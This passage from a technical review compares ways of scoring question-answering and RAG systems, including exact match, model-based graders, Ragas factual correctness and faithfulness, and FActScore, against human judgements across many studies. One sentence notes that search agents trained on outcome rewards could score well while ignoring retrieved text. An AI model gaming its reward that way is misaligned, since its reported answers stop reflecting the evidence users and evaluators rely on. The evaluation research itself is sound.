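| EMDR² (writes answers from Wikipedia passages) | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

On average, the human scores were 24 points higher than exact match. The gap was much larger for InstructGPT, which tended to write long statements unless it was given samples of the short answers the test required. The samples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human score by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement was in format.

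Exact match also ranked the systems badly. It ranked EMDR² first and both versions of InstructGPT last, while people ranked InstructGPT with samples first. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match and only 0.37 for word-overlap F1.

The researchers then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected:

| Reason for the mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | 50.3% | "ordinary citizens" for "citizens" |
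| List question | 20.6% | A nature reserve in the Philippines that was missing from an incomplete list |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "July 4, 1960" for "1960" |
| Faulty data | 14% | The reference gave the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group, but the answer is Mestizos |

Checking whether the answer contains the reference would fix some of these failures. In about 10% of the failures, the reference appeared word for word inside a longer explanation. This check would also accept the answer "July 4, 1960" when the reference is "1960", but not the reverse. String comparison can't fix a wrong reference or an ambiguous question.

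Kamalloo and colleagues also gave InstructGPT the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. This grader still rejected 149 of the 493 answers, and GPT-4 rejected 137. On list questions, both rejected about half of the correct answers that exact match had missed.

The graders also accepted wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that InstructGPT gave without samples, 47 contained information that the researchers could not trace to a source. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of these and the GPT-4 grader accepted 9. As a result, the InstructGPT grader scored the version without samples higher, 77.1% to 67.8%, while people rated the version with samples higher. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation. That was a reasonable view of the graders of 2023, but GPT-4's lower error count suggested that better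 models would make better graders.

### The gap in later models

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the same problem with three small open models from 2024. They asked each model for 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about people's spouses and about the authors, manufacturers and record labels of various works and products. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared the answers with the references. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and used them to estimate how many correct answers each method found:

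| Question about | Correct answers found by exact match | Correct answers found by the grader | Answers accepted by the grader that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 19.5% | About 100% | 96.4% |
| Author | 35.0% | About 100% | 94.0% |
| Manufacturer | 18.6% | About 100% | 90.8% |
| Record label | 39.6% | About 100% | 100% |

Exact match missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, even though the prompts told the models to reply with only a name. The miss rate is probably lower in ordinary use. Judging by the number of answers in the data, the researchers merged identical ones, so a common wording that matched the reference counted only once, the same as a rare variant. A system that gives its single most likely answer would probably match more often.

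Exact match still had an overall accuracy above 98% on the same data, because it rejected every wrong answer and wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1.

The problem persists with stronger models. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles in 51 languages for *CulturalRiddles* and tested 28 model configurations on them. Native speakers judged 68,067 distinct answers. Exact match rejected many answers that the speakers accepted, and it changed the ranking of the models.

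### Grading against a reference answer

For free-form answers, evaluators have largely replaced exact match with a model that reads the question, the reference and the answer. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, uses three grades:

- Correct: the answer contains the reference and does not contradict it, as in "It was the engineer Ada Venn."
- Incorrect: the answer contradicts the reference, even with a hedge, as in "Ada Quill, I think."
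- Not attempted: the answer neither gives the reference nor contradicts it, as in "I don't know who designed it."

Exact match counts abstentions as errors, while the third grade separates them. If a system gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 30, its exact match score is at most 60%. With three grades, the evaluator can also report that the system was right on 60 of the 70 questions it attempted, or 86%.

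Gekhman and colleagues found that neither a simple prompt nor a general request to reason first was good enough for the grader, so they wrote it a short decision procedure. For a question about a spouse, the grader checks that the reference and the answer each name a person, decides whether they are the same person, and double-checks any mismatch. It ignores spelling mistakes, abbreviations and hedges, and it can also report that the reference itself is faulty.

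Recent language-model graders agree with people on roughly nine answers in ten. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to give one of three grades to answers from four leading models. The grader agreed with human annotators on 90.1% to 93.4% of the answers (a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88) and ranked the models in the same order. It was slightly lenient, giving full marks 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points more often than people did. This gap was largest for its own answers, but the differences between models are too small to establish a bias. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember earlier events, used the open model Qwen3 32B as a yes-or-no grader, which matched the human verdict on 278 of 300 answers (92.7%).

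Neither test used RAG answers, but *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) did. Its questions required a system to combine two news articles, and three models graded the answers by majority vote. The panel's kappa with people was 0.71, lower than in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. As a check on the test, people also answered 200 of the questions, and the panel marked 15% of their answers wrong. A manual review found that 5% of all the answers were wrong and that the panel had wrongly rejected 2%. The other 8% involved ambiguous or otherwise faulty questions, which therefore caused more of the apparent errors than the graders did.

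Faulty reference answers affect a grader as much as they affect exact match. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) cites earlier research that found outdated reference answers for 24–64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular datasets. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran reduced the problem in their own dataset by putting dates in the questions, for example by asking which branches of a café opened from 2000 to 2024.

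Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's questions all have lists as answers, which exact match handles especially badly. If a system writes "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots", puts the teams in a different order or adds one wrong team, the whole list scores 0. A grader that reads the whole list at once tends to be too lenient, accepting a list if most items look plausible. Their software therefore pairs each item in the output with at most one item in the reference, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall. A model then grades each pair, and any item left over in the output counts as wrong. If the reference has four teams and the system lists five, three of them correct, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67.

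Open-ended questions are harder still, because one reference can't cover every good answer. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun et al., 2026) compared a traditional accuracy score, based on reference answers, with human scores for RAG answers. The correlation was 0.369 for questions with a definite answer and 0.014 for open-ended ones. The human score averaged completeness, conciseness and support from the retrieved passages, so even a perfect measure of correctness would not have matched it fully. But the near-zero correlation suggests that the references were almost useless for judging open-ended answers.

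### RAGAS scores that use a reference answer

The Ragas library has two main scores that compare the claims in an answer with those in a reference. For factual correctness, the judge splits both texts into claims and checks each set against the other text. Ragas' *Factual Correctness* page defines three counts:

- TP is the number of claims in the answer that the reference supports.
- FP is the number of claims in the answer that the reference does not support.
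- FN is the number of claims in the reference that are missing from the answer.

The software uses these counts to calculate precision and recall:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Factual correctness is the F1 of the two, calculated with the same formula as word-overlap F1.

In the documentation's example, the answer states only that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, while the reference also gives its height as 1,000 feet. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the F1 score is 0.67. A developer who doesn't want to penalise short answers can choose precision alone, which works like FActScore with the reference as the knowledge source.

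When the judge splits an answer into claims, the atomicity setting controls how small the claims are, and the coverage setting controls how much detail they keep. Both are low by default, according to the library's *Metrics* reference, and this makes errors easier to miss. With low coverage, the claims from the documentation's sentence about Marie Curie include her work as a physicist and her research on radioactivity but omit her Polish and French nationality. If an answer called her German, the same kind of split would remove the mistake before the check. High coverage is therefore safer for factual questions.

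Answer correctness combines the same F1 with a measure of similar meaning:

answer correctness = 0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × semantic similarity

Semantic similarity comes from embeddings, as in answer relevance. The default weights in the *Metrics* reference are 0.75 for F1 and 0.25 for similarity, and users can change them. Ragas' *Answer Correctness* page gives the reference "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the answer "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". The year is a true positive, Spain is a false positive and Germany is a false negative, so F1 is 0.5. If the similarity were 0.9, the final score would be 0.375 + 0.225, or 0.6.

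The similarity term makes the score harder to interpret. In another example from the documentation, the answer dates the first Super Bowl to "Jan 15, 1967" and the reference has "January 15, 1967". The answer is entirely correct but scores 0.95. The term also raises the scores of wrong answers. If the date were the answer's only claim and the year were wrong, its F1 would be 0, but it could still score over 0.2 because the two sentences are so alike. The factual correctness metric leaves this term out and is usually the better choice for checking facts.

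Factual correctness has a disadvantage with short references. The judge receives the question when computing answer correctness but not when computing factual correctness. Without the question, the reference "Ada Venn" is just a name, with nothing to indicate that she designed the bridge. References for factual correctness should therefore be full sentences.

Ragas also has a metric called answer accuracy, in which the judge rates the whole answer against the reference twice, with a different prompt each time. According to Ragas' *nvidia metrics* page, the score is the average of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score doesn't show which claim in the answer was wrong.

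### When exact match is the better tool

Exact match is free, takes almost no time and gives the same result on every run, whereas changing the judge model can alter a score even if the answers stay the same. It also rarely accepts a wrong answer if the reference is right. It suits questions whose answer is a name, number, date or label from a fixed list, as long as the prompt specifies the format. For example, "When did the bridge open?" works better with "Give only the year" added. An answer with the right year in the wrong format still scores 0, so reading a sample of the failures is useful.

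Numbers and dates need more careful treatment than the usual normalisation. Deleting punctuation turns "3.5" into "35" and "-5" into "5", so exact match would accept some badly wrong numbers. It would also reject "4 July 1960" when the reference is "July 4, 1960". The software should compare numbers by value and convert dates to a single format before comparing them. For measurements, it should allow a margin of error. For example, Kamalloo and colleagues accepted "about 3.99 degrees" where the reference had 3.97.

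Names are easier to handle if the evaluator lists the common variants in advance or writes a pattern that covers them. Kamalloo and colleagues tested patterns on an older set of 444 questions. The pattern-based scores were on average 9.9 points below human scores, compared with 24 points for exact match on NQ-open. The two question sets were different, so patterns may not account for the whole improvement.

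Exact match can also reduce the number of calls to a model-based grader. Gekhman and colleagues accepted every exact match and sent only the remaining answers to the grader. This would have saved more than half of the calls for EMDR², which scored 53.2% on exact match, but only about one in eight for InstructGPT without samples. They used exact match alone to find questions that a model could already answer, because they needed 500 reliable examples of each type and didn't mind missing others.

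## When do claim-based scores and exact match disagree?

Exact match, RAGAS faithfulness and factual precision each compare an answer with a different text, so their scores can conflict even when all three work properly. Suppose an evaluator asks a RAG system short questions about the Harlow Bridge. The reference answers are "Ada Venn" for the designer, "1932" for the opening year and "410 metres" for the length, and all three match the trusted source.

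| Question and answer | Context | Exact match | RAGAS faithfulness | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed it? "The bridge was designed by Ada Venn." | Names Ada Venn | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Who designed it? "Ada Venn" | Doesn't mention the designer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| When did it open? "1931" | An old passage gives 1931 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| How long is it? "The passages do not state its length." | Doesn't mention the length | 0 | 0, 1 or undefined | Left out of the average |

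Each score is correct by its own definition. The full sentence about Ada Venn is true and supported by the context, but it fails exact match because its wording differs from the reference. The bare name passes exact match, but it is not faithful because the model recalled it from memory instead of taking it from the context. The wrong date is faithful because it follows from the passage, even though the reference and the trusted source both contradict it.

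The last answer, an abstention, is the best one available from that context, but it does not reliably score well on any of these metrics. Exact match counts abstentions as wrong, their faithfulness score depends on whether the judge finds a claim in them, and FActScore excludes them by definition. Training can therefore move the scores in opposite directions. KnowRL, for example, raised accuracy on attempted questions but produced fewer correct answers.

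An exact-match score of 0 with a faithfulness score of 1 can result from a harmless difference in wording, as in the first row, or from a false passage, as in the third.

### Different wording and wrong passages

Differences in wording are a common cause of disagreement. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) scored 171,228 answers with both exact match and a judge model that had the reference answer. The two disagreed on 32.0% of the answers, and in every case exact match rejected an answer that the judge accepted, though some of those acceptances may have been mistakes. As the system received more passages, its answers grew longer and exact match scores gradually fell. When the passages were diverse, the judge found more correct answers with more passages, so exact match fell even though the system had improved.

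Claim-based scores and exact match disagree more seriously when the retrieved passage is wrong. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) gave models 715 questions about telecom standards, with one retrieved passage each. They scored the answers with RAGAS factual correctness, which doesn't penalise different wording.

| Model | Retrieved passage | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
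|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Right | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | Wrong | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B, further fine-tuned | Right | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, further fine-tuned | Wrong | 0.58 | 0.36 |

When the passage was wrong, the first model's factual correctness fell by 0.53 but its faithfulness fell by only 0.20, because it mostly repeated the passage. The fine-tuned model was less faithful to wrong passages and more often correct. Roychowdhury and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the model gained in training, though they would have preferred that it not answer.

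Experts also judged whether each answer was correct. Across three versions of the model, an answer with a faithfulness score above 0.7 had a 74–79% chance of being correct. For factual correctness above 0.7, the chance was 87–96%, and requiring both scores to be high added at most one point. Combining the scores helped more with finding errors. An answer that scored below 0.3 on both had an 84–89% chance of being wrong, compared with 70–79% for a low score on either one alone.

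### RAGAS scores as fault detectors

In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) tested whether RAGAS scores drop when a change to the documents makes a system's answer wrong. They were developing a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's output changes as it should when its input changes. For example, adding irrelevant text to a document should not change the answer.

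The experiment used 300 questions from each of five datasets and ran each question with 19 alterations, for 28,500 runs in total. The alterations included adding typos or off-topic sentences, splitting the documents differently, and inserting a statement that contradicted the original. In the four financial datasets the answers are numbers, so the software compared them directly with the reference answers. The fifth dataset, RepLiQA, consists of documents about invented people and places, and a judge model graded those answers for correctness.

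A RAGAS score below 0.3 counted as detecting a fault. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | RepLiQA | Four financial datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.456 | 0.128–0.176 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.336 | 0.113–0.131 |
| Context precision | 0.443 | 0.083–0.164 |
| Context recall | 0.570 | 0.093–0.171 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.927 | 1.000 |

The best RAGAS result, 0.570, came from context recall, which uses the reference answer. Faithfulness does not use the reference answer, so it cannot flag an answer that follows a planted false passage, just as it could not flag the wrong date for the Harlow Bridge. If the context contains both the original statement and the planted one, it supports an answer based on either.

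Planted contradictions caused faults in 11.5% to 27.6% of runs, more than any other alteration. Kim and colleagues say the system should adopt the new statement or point out the conflict, so they count keeping the old answer as a fault. Elsewhere, however, they call a system faulty for adopting a planted statement. A faithfulness score would miss both kinds of fault if some passage supported the answer.

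A harmless change can have the same effect. When asked what obstacle a runner called Emily had faced in her marathon training, the system first gave the correct answer, a minor ankle sprain. After the researchers moved the boundaries between chunks, it retrieved a different piece of the document and answered that she had struggled to fit running around a full-time job. That answer was wrong according to the reference answer but probably faithful to the retrieved text.

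The financial scores are so low partly because only about 6% of those runs contained faults. A detector that flagged every run would score between 0.11 and 0.13. Answer relevancy came close to this, catching about 99% of the faults, but at least 93% of its alarms were false. Faithfulness caught 37% to 63% of the faults, and about nine in ten of its alarms were false. The paper does not explain these false alarms, but many of the questions require arithmetic on figures in the documents, and Mohammadi's test showed that a RAGAS judge may reject correct calculations.

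The choice of questions also affected the results. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly with retrieval and incorrectly without it, in all ten trials. This makes faults rarer and removes most answers that are correct from memory, where faithfulness and exact match would also disagree. It helps their own method too, which compares the new answer with the original one. Since the original was always correct, this is almost the same as comparing the new answer with the reference. They acknowledge that a score of 1.000 on the financial data is expected.

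The threshold of 0.3 is lenient for answers with several claims. If the context supports two of three claims, the score is 0.67 and the answer passes. Kim and colleagues report that thresholds of 0 and 0.5 made little difference, but this answer would pass at those levels too. For a one-claim answer, the score is either 0 or 1, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

The study by Kim and colleagues shows that a developer can't rely on RAGAS scores to drop when a change to the documents breaks an answer. It is not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because RAGAS assesses one answer with its context, while their method compares two runs. Kim and colleagues do not present RAGAS as a test of robustness.

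### Which scores agree with people?

In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) tested scores from Ragas and three other software libraries on a RAG system that the telecoms company Orange was developing. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about the company's documents, including 15 that the documents could not answer. Two raters marked each of the system's answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, which covered accuracy, relevance and level of detail. Their marks had a correlation of 0.85.

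The faithfulness and hallucination scores, which do not use the reference answer, correlated weakly with the raters' marks. Scores from the RAGChecker library, which compare the answer's claims with the reference, correlated very strongly. METEOR, an older word-matching score from machine translation, did surprisingly well. The raters marked overall quality rather than support from the context, so the weak correlation for faithfulness does not show that it fails to measure that support.

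Brabant warns against reading too much into the strong correlations, because the study tested only one system. A score that measured only question difficulty would also correlate with the marks, since systems do better on easy questions. But every system would get the same score, so it would be useless for choosing between them. One of RAGChecker's scores assesses only the retrieved passages, yet its correlation with the marks for the answers was close to 0.7. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone could explain this and recommends testing at least two systems. The weak correlations are easier to interpret, because they show that those scores do not measure overall quality.

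In 2024, Oro, Granata and colleagues, in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, found a similar difference between two RAGAS scores. They used 100 English questions about books and films from the NarrativeQA dataset, and 50 Italian questions about asset management. Three annotators agreed on a mark from 1 to 5 for each answer. These are the rank correlations with the annotators' marks:

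| Score | Uses the reference? | Books | Films | Italian finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM (a small model trained to compare answers) | Yes | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| RAGAS answer correctness, GPT-3.5 as judge | Yes | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| RAGAS answer correctness, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Yes | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| RAGAS answer relevance, GPT-3.5 as judge | No | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| RAGAS answer relevance, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | No | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

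When both metrics used the same judge, answer correctness beat answer relevance in every comparison except the one on Italian questions with GPT-3.5. A reference answer therefore helps only if the judge can use it, although 50 questions are too few for a precise comparison. Oro and colleagues tested only one system, so Brabant's warning applies here too. They report no results for faithfulness or exact match.

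Choi and colleagues used answers from eight models and compared word-matching scores with claim-based ones. Their own method, Q-CARE, splits the question into smaller questions and the answer into claims, and uses no reference answer. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The table gives each score's correlation with human judgements:

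| Score | What people judged | Definite answer | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Overall quality | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Q-CARE | Overall quality | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| RAGAS | Completeness | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Q-CARE | Completeness | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RAGAS | Support from the passages | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Q-CARE | Support from the passages | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Q-CARE's results suggest that a score can agree moderately well with human judgments without using a reference answer. But the annotators followed Q-CARE's steps and definitions, which gave it an advantage over RAGAS. The correlation of 0.14 for RAGAS faithfulness is still worrying, because that score is supposed to measure support from the passages. Both methods used the same judge model, so the difference must come from their prompts and procedures or from how closely they fit the annotators' instructions. The results do not show whether RAGAS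 is better than word matching, because people judged overall quality for ROUGE-L and narrower qualities for RAGAS.

### Do the scores rank systems alike?

In the available comparisons, faithfulness and exact match often rank systems differently. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports both scores for its four main configurations, with collections ranging from about 5,000 to 200,000 documents. These are the results for the smallest and largest collections:

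| Configuration | Exact match, 5,000 | Faithfulness, 5,000 | Exact match, 200,000 | Faithfulness, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.163 | 0.739 | 0.093 | 0.793 |
| Balanced | 0.132 | 0.911 | 0.070 | 0.838 |
| Max-reliable | 0.101 | 0.916 | 0.070 | 0.843 |
| Speed | 0.093 | 0.524 | 0.023 | 0.463 |

Standard had the highest exact-match score at all five collection sizes tested but always came third for faithfulness. Speed, which used the weakest retrieval model, was last on both. On the smallest collection, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0. The rankings probably differ partly because Balanced and Max-reliable check their drafts repeatedly before answering, while Standard answers directly. This checking makes answers better supported by the passages but doesn't bring their wording closer to a reference.

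The exact-match differences are small, however. Each run had only 43 questions, so Standard's lead with 200,000 documents is one question. The faithfulness gaps between Standard and the two checking configurations are more convincing on the smallest collection, where they are 0.17 or more, than on the largest, where they are about 0.05.

The two scores can also move in opposite directions for one system. As the collection grew, Standard's exact-match score fell from 0.163 to 0.093 while its faithfulness rose from 0.739 to 0.793. The paper suggests that a larger collection offers more passages that can support an answer, even if the best passage is harder to find. It also suggests that when the passages are less useful, the model may give vaguer answers, which are easy to support but unlikely to match a reference.

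Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found a similar mismatch in search agents, which are models that reason in writing and run searches as they go. Their faithfulness score is not the RAGAS one. A judge decides whether the reasoning after each search makes proper use of the retrieved text. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries:

| Model | Exact match | Faithfulness of the reasoning |
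|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B, "format" version | 0.488 | 0.241 |
| Search-R1 7B | 0.480 | 0.685 |
| DeSA 7B | 0.468 | 0.255 |
| ReSearch 7B, instruct version | 0.415 | 0.692 |
| ReSearch 7B, base version | 0.396 | 0.707 |
| DeSA 3B | 0.375 | 0.182 |

Two versions of Search-R1 had almost the same exact-match score, but one was nearly three times as faithful as the other. Across the six models, Kendall's tau between exact match and faithfulness is −0.2, although six models are too few to establish a negative relationship. The developers trained these models with rewards for the final result, so a model could earn a high reward while ignoring the text it retrieved. When Zhou and colleagues also rewarded faithful reasoning, faithfulness was about 14% higher than in a comparable Search-R1 model and the share of correct answers also rose, so the two goals are compatible.

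### The missing comparison for FActScore

None of these studies ran FActScore alongside exact match. The comparison would be almost meaningless for the long texts FActScore is meant for, because two accurate biographies of the same person are almost never identical. Exact match would give nearly every biography 0, regardless of its accuracy.

FActScore was not designed for short answers, but an evaluator can fairly compare it with exact match on them by turning off its length penalty. An answer with one claim then scores either 0 or 1 under both metrics. The two scores should disagree mainly when the answer's wording differs from the reference, when the trusted source lacks the fact, or when the judge makes a mistake.

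Another option is to rank models by their FActScores on biographies and by exact match on short questions about the same people. If the rankings differed, the cause could be the difference in tasks rather than in scoring methods. A model might give someone's birthplace correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in a biography after confusing that person with someone else. To tell which caused the difference, people would have to check both the short answers and the claims in the biographies.
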